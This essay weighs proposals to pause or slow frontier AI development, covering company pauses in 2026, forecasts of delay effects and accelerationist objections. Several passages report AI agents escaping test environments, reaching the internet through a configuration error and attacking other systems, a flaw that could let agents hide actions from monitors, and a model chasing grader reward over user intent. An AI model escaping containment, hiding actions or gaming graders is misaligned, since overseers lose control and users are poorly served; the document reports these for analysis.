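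Lifland's proposal is also a delay, though a much longer one. He would keep development on hold until researchers know with high confidence how to build dangerously capable AI safely, and he doesn't think they are a year or two away from that. If negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development, as slowly as America could manage without losing. Because he would abandon the delay for fear of Chinese dominance, his plan is not relinquishment, and it already concedes part of the domination claim.

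The October 2025 statement sets two conditions for lifting its proposed ban on superintelligence. Both could be met, but the statement names nobody to judge whether they have been. Scientists rarely reach broad agreement about a machine that nobody has built, and a determined minority could always say that the agreement was not broad enough. Depending on how officials define "development", the ban could also cover research that might produce the evidence needed for agreement. However, it applies only to superintelligence. Companies could still make driverless cars and systems for designing drugs, so an accelerationist who calls it a ban on AI is exaggerating.

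The treaty of unlimited duration that Yudkowsky and Soares propose comes closest to relinquishment. Governments could leave or amend it, and Yudkowsky has suggested that people with artificially enhanced intelligence might one day solve the alignment problem. But no date or test would oblige anyone to reopen the question. The stagnation claim is therefore a serious objection to this treaty, and Yudkowsky and Soares can't answer it by saying that they want only a pause.

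They can answer it with their estimate of the danger, since they think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Suppose the transition risk is 95% today and a long ban would cut it to 50%, but the ban has an even chance of never ending. The chance of a good outcome is then 5% without the ban and 25% with it. (The numbers are invented and leave out other dangers in the meantime.) Someone who puts the transition risk at 5% would find the same ban disastrous. The two sides disagree about how dangerous AI is, and both can understand the difference between delay and relinquishment.

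Setting out OpenAI's position, Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. This concession applies only to superintelligence, not to AI in general. Altman wrote on X the same day that he loves "technological acceleration" but loves "people more", a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

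The thresholds in OpenAI's plan would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10, and a better model scores lower. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for shared measures of this kind on 22 November. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, he admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its own figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The company hasn't said what the first limit would be, who would verify it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

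### The pauses that companies carried out

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents in 2026 in which AI agents from several leading companies got out of their test environments and attacked other organizations' systems. After these incidents, companies that had ignored the 2023 letter began to stop some of their own work.

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it planned to release. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, says the company used the time to strengthen security and monitoring and said it was ready to slow down again. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had delayed its largest planned training run for longer and started it on 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted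 outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had stopped using its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models. It said it would resume once it was confident in its new safeguards, but did not set a date.

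This pause has ended. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length in its title. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, but eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, which is also the date in OpenAI's earlier account.)

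OpenAI spent the eleven days having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, moved between machines and reached the live internet. The company repaired the flaws and cut off internet access for training. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported separately that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the people monitoring them. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

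Amodei thinks the pause proposed in the 2023 letter made little sense at the time because nobody could have said what to do with it, a question the repairs partly answer. He compares studying the dangers of the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This supports Bostrom's advice to save a pause for late in the process. Amodei's objection is less fair to the people who signed the letter, since they also wanted time to write rules, which doesn't require a powerful model. Three years later, Amodei and OpenAI are both still asking for common rules.

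Eleven days was enough to repair the safeguards around the models but probably not to change how the models behave. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that it "seems pretty misaligned to me", because it often pursues what an automated grader would reward instead of what the user wanted. His judgment is weaker evidence than a controlled test because it rests on users' reports and his own impressions, but it is a reason not to assume that a delayed model is safe.

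Anthropic announced the latest delay on 30 November. It is postponing the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. No particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require.

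In each of these cases, the company that stopped the work also decided when to restart it. Accelerationists fear that officials will keep finding reasons to extend a pause. The risk with a voluntary pause is that it ends too soon, because a company that loses money and falls further behind its competitors each week has a strong reason to decide that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it made the decision without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to similar standards.

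The quick restarts are therefore poor evidence about what would happen to a legal or international ban. No government ordered these pauses, no inspectors enforced them, and no other country had to agree to end them. The people in charge wanted to resume, as the biologists had in 1974. OpenAI's return to work after eleven days doesn't count against the accelerationist prediction that a global AI agency would resist giving up its powers. Barnett was worried about indefinite pauses imposed by law, which nobody has yet tried on AI.

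The pauses count against a cruder prediction, that developers who accept the principle of slowing down will never resume. OpenAI stopped because its own staff had found something alarming, which also counts against the idea that only a world government could make anyone stop.

### How much time the delays buy

Lifland's post gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model for forecasting AI progress. If, from January 2027, the law imposed a 60-to-90-day wait on every improved AI model, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about 3.5 to 5 months later. A 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks. Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

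The six-week postponement has little effect because Anthropic's researchers will keep working during it, and can improve their methods and begin in January with a better design. The waiting period has more effect because each time it applies, it slows the process in which each model helps build the next.

Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "substantial". He says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He and Lifland can both be right. Six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead and make almost no difference to when the world gets dangerous AI, because other companies are still developing their models.

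One can also use the estimates to quantify the lives-lost claim, by comparing the deaths during each delay with the cut in extinction risk that would outweigh them. This again relies on the generous assumption that the delay postpones a superintelligence that would have prevented every death from its first day.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Deaths in that time | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
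| Anthropic's six-week postponement | 2 to 3 days | 340,000 to 510,000 | About 0.005 percentage points |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 4 weeks | About 5 million | 0.06 points |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | 3.5 to 5 months | 18 to 26 million | 0.2 to 0.3 points |
| Amodei's extra year or two | 1 to 2 years | 60 to 120 million | 0.75 to 1.5 points |

The number of deaths is large enough that the claim deserves an answer. But anyone who puts the transition risk at 5% or more, as the typical AI researcher in surveys does, needs only modest confidence in safety research to accept the shorter delays. To justify Amodei's delay of a year or two, safety research would have to reduce a 5% risk by between a seventh and a third. Barnett, who doubts that extra time helps much, could reasonably reject that delay.

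Lifland describes his figures as highly uncertain medians. They come from people who think AI is very dangerous and want a longer delay. Any bias from those views might lead them either to play down small measures or to praise any measure at all.

### Whether measured progress slowed

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many AI tests into a single score. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, as Globaia explains.

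Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released just after its August pause, at 167. That is 17 points above GPT-5, released about thirteen months earlier, an average gain of nearly 16 points a year. The score shows no sign of a slowdown in September, but most of the work on Astra came before the pause, so the comparison would look much the same even if OpenAI had made no progress in August.

The index couldn't have detected these pauses in any case. At 14 points a year, the industry gains about 0.4 points in eleven days, half a point in two weeks and 1.6 points in six weeks. Epoch's uncertainty range for a single model is about 3 to 5 points wide. If each score has an error of roughly 2 points either way, the difference between two models is uncertain by nearly 3 points. Progress across the industry would have to stop for more than two months, or fall by half for about five, before the index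 could reliably show the change. Epoch also recalculates the whole index as it adds new models and tests, which can shift old scores by a few points.

Only one or two companies paused at a time, and a training pause affects released models weeks or months later. To find the effect of OpenAI's September pause, someone would have to know when GPT-6.2 Astra would otherwise have been released and what it would have been able to do.

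The pace of releases didn't look slow. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new Astra scores 5.2 points higher than the September version on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's newest model led a separate index run by Artificial Analysis that month. METR, which Anthropic let examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, largely because AI was helping with the work.

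This should reassure people who fear that a pause would wreck the industry, but not people who want a real slowdown, because companies' actions so far have been too small to detect against the underlying acceleration.

Investors do not seem to have minded either. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay, which shows that a company could announce a delay without an immediate collapse in its value. The rise is not proof that caution raises a company's value, because one day's trading can have many causes and Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks.

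### The replies of September 2026

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed with Amodei's first essay that AI needed to slow down. Others in Silicon Valley objected within hours. *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, by Huang and Isaac in the New York Times, collected their replies.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, told the companies that if they did not want superintelligence they could simply "agree not to build it". He thought demanding a particular set of rules first would look like blackmail. A month earlier he had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the unpopular American offices that license drivers (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*). Senator John Cornyn similarly said developers were free to slow down, but their competitors, including America's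 adversaries, would not.

Sacks has a point about sincerity, since Anthropic could have postponed its training in September but waited until the end of November. But his advice ignores the companies' stated reason for wanting rules, which is that each may prefer that everyone slow down and still refuse to do it alone. Competition law can also make it risky for rivals to agree on limits, which is why Amodei says some kinds of coordination need government support.

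Sacks and Cornyn objected to compulsory rules and to losing ground to China, but not to a voluntary slowdown. They could hardly have told companies to go ahead with one if they believed the accelerationist claim that every delay in AI is a form of murder or a step towards the end of civilization. Trump's refusal to put brakes on AI rests on the same fear of losing ground to China.

Several critics suspected the companies' motives. Jensen Huang had said at a conference the week before that laboratories were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, compared the leading laboratories to a cartel that wanted to bend competition rules and dictate terms to everyone else. The investor Bill Gurley said the evaluators should be people the companies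 don't know, because critics thought Anthropic was too close to METR and Redwood Research.

The timing of Anthropic's calls for a slowdown gave accelerationists grounds for criticism. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that an earlier appeal from the company, in June, came days after it had reportedly filed to do so. A leading company can gain from a rule that keeps every competitor in its current position. Karpf does not conclude that companies should race. He calls an uncontrolled race for market share a recipe for the worst outcomes, and asks why the people running it should be trusted to police it.

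Sacks had made a similar accusation in October 2025, when he said that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, was using fear to get favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. Either way, the suspicion is a good reason to have independent people set and check the thresholds, but it doesn't show that slowing down is dangerous.

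American opponents of a slowdown feared that it would hand the lead to China, but the Chinese government was hostile for the opposite reason. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep America's monopoly. The complaint has some basis, because Amodei does want to keep the export controls on chips.

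An accelerationist who cares more about the speed of AI over decades than its speed this winter can also favour pacing. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up the idea in a subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", which adapts a saying popular among soldiers. If a swarm of AI agents did serious damage, frightened governments might impose a far longer and clumsier halt than any company would choose, much as governments sharply restricted nuclear power after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. A pause of a few weeks to prevent such an accident could therefore bring advanced AI sooner. The argument fails if the accident would never have happened, or if the pause itself makes governments more willing to impose others.
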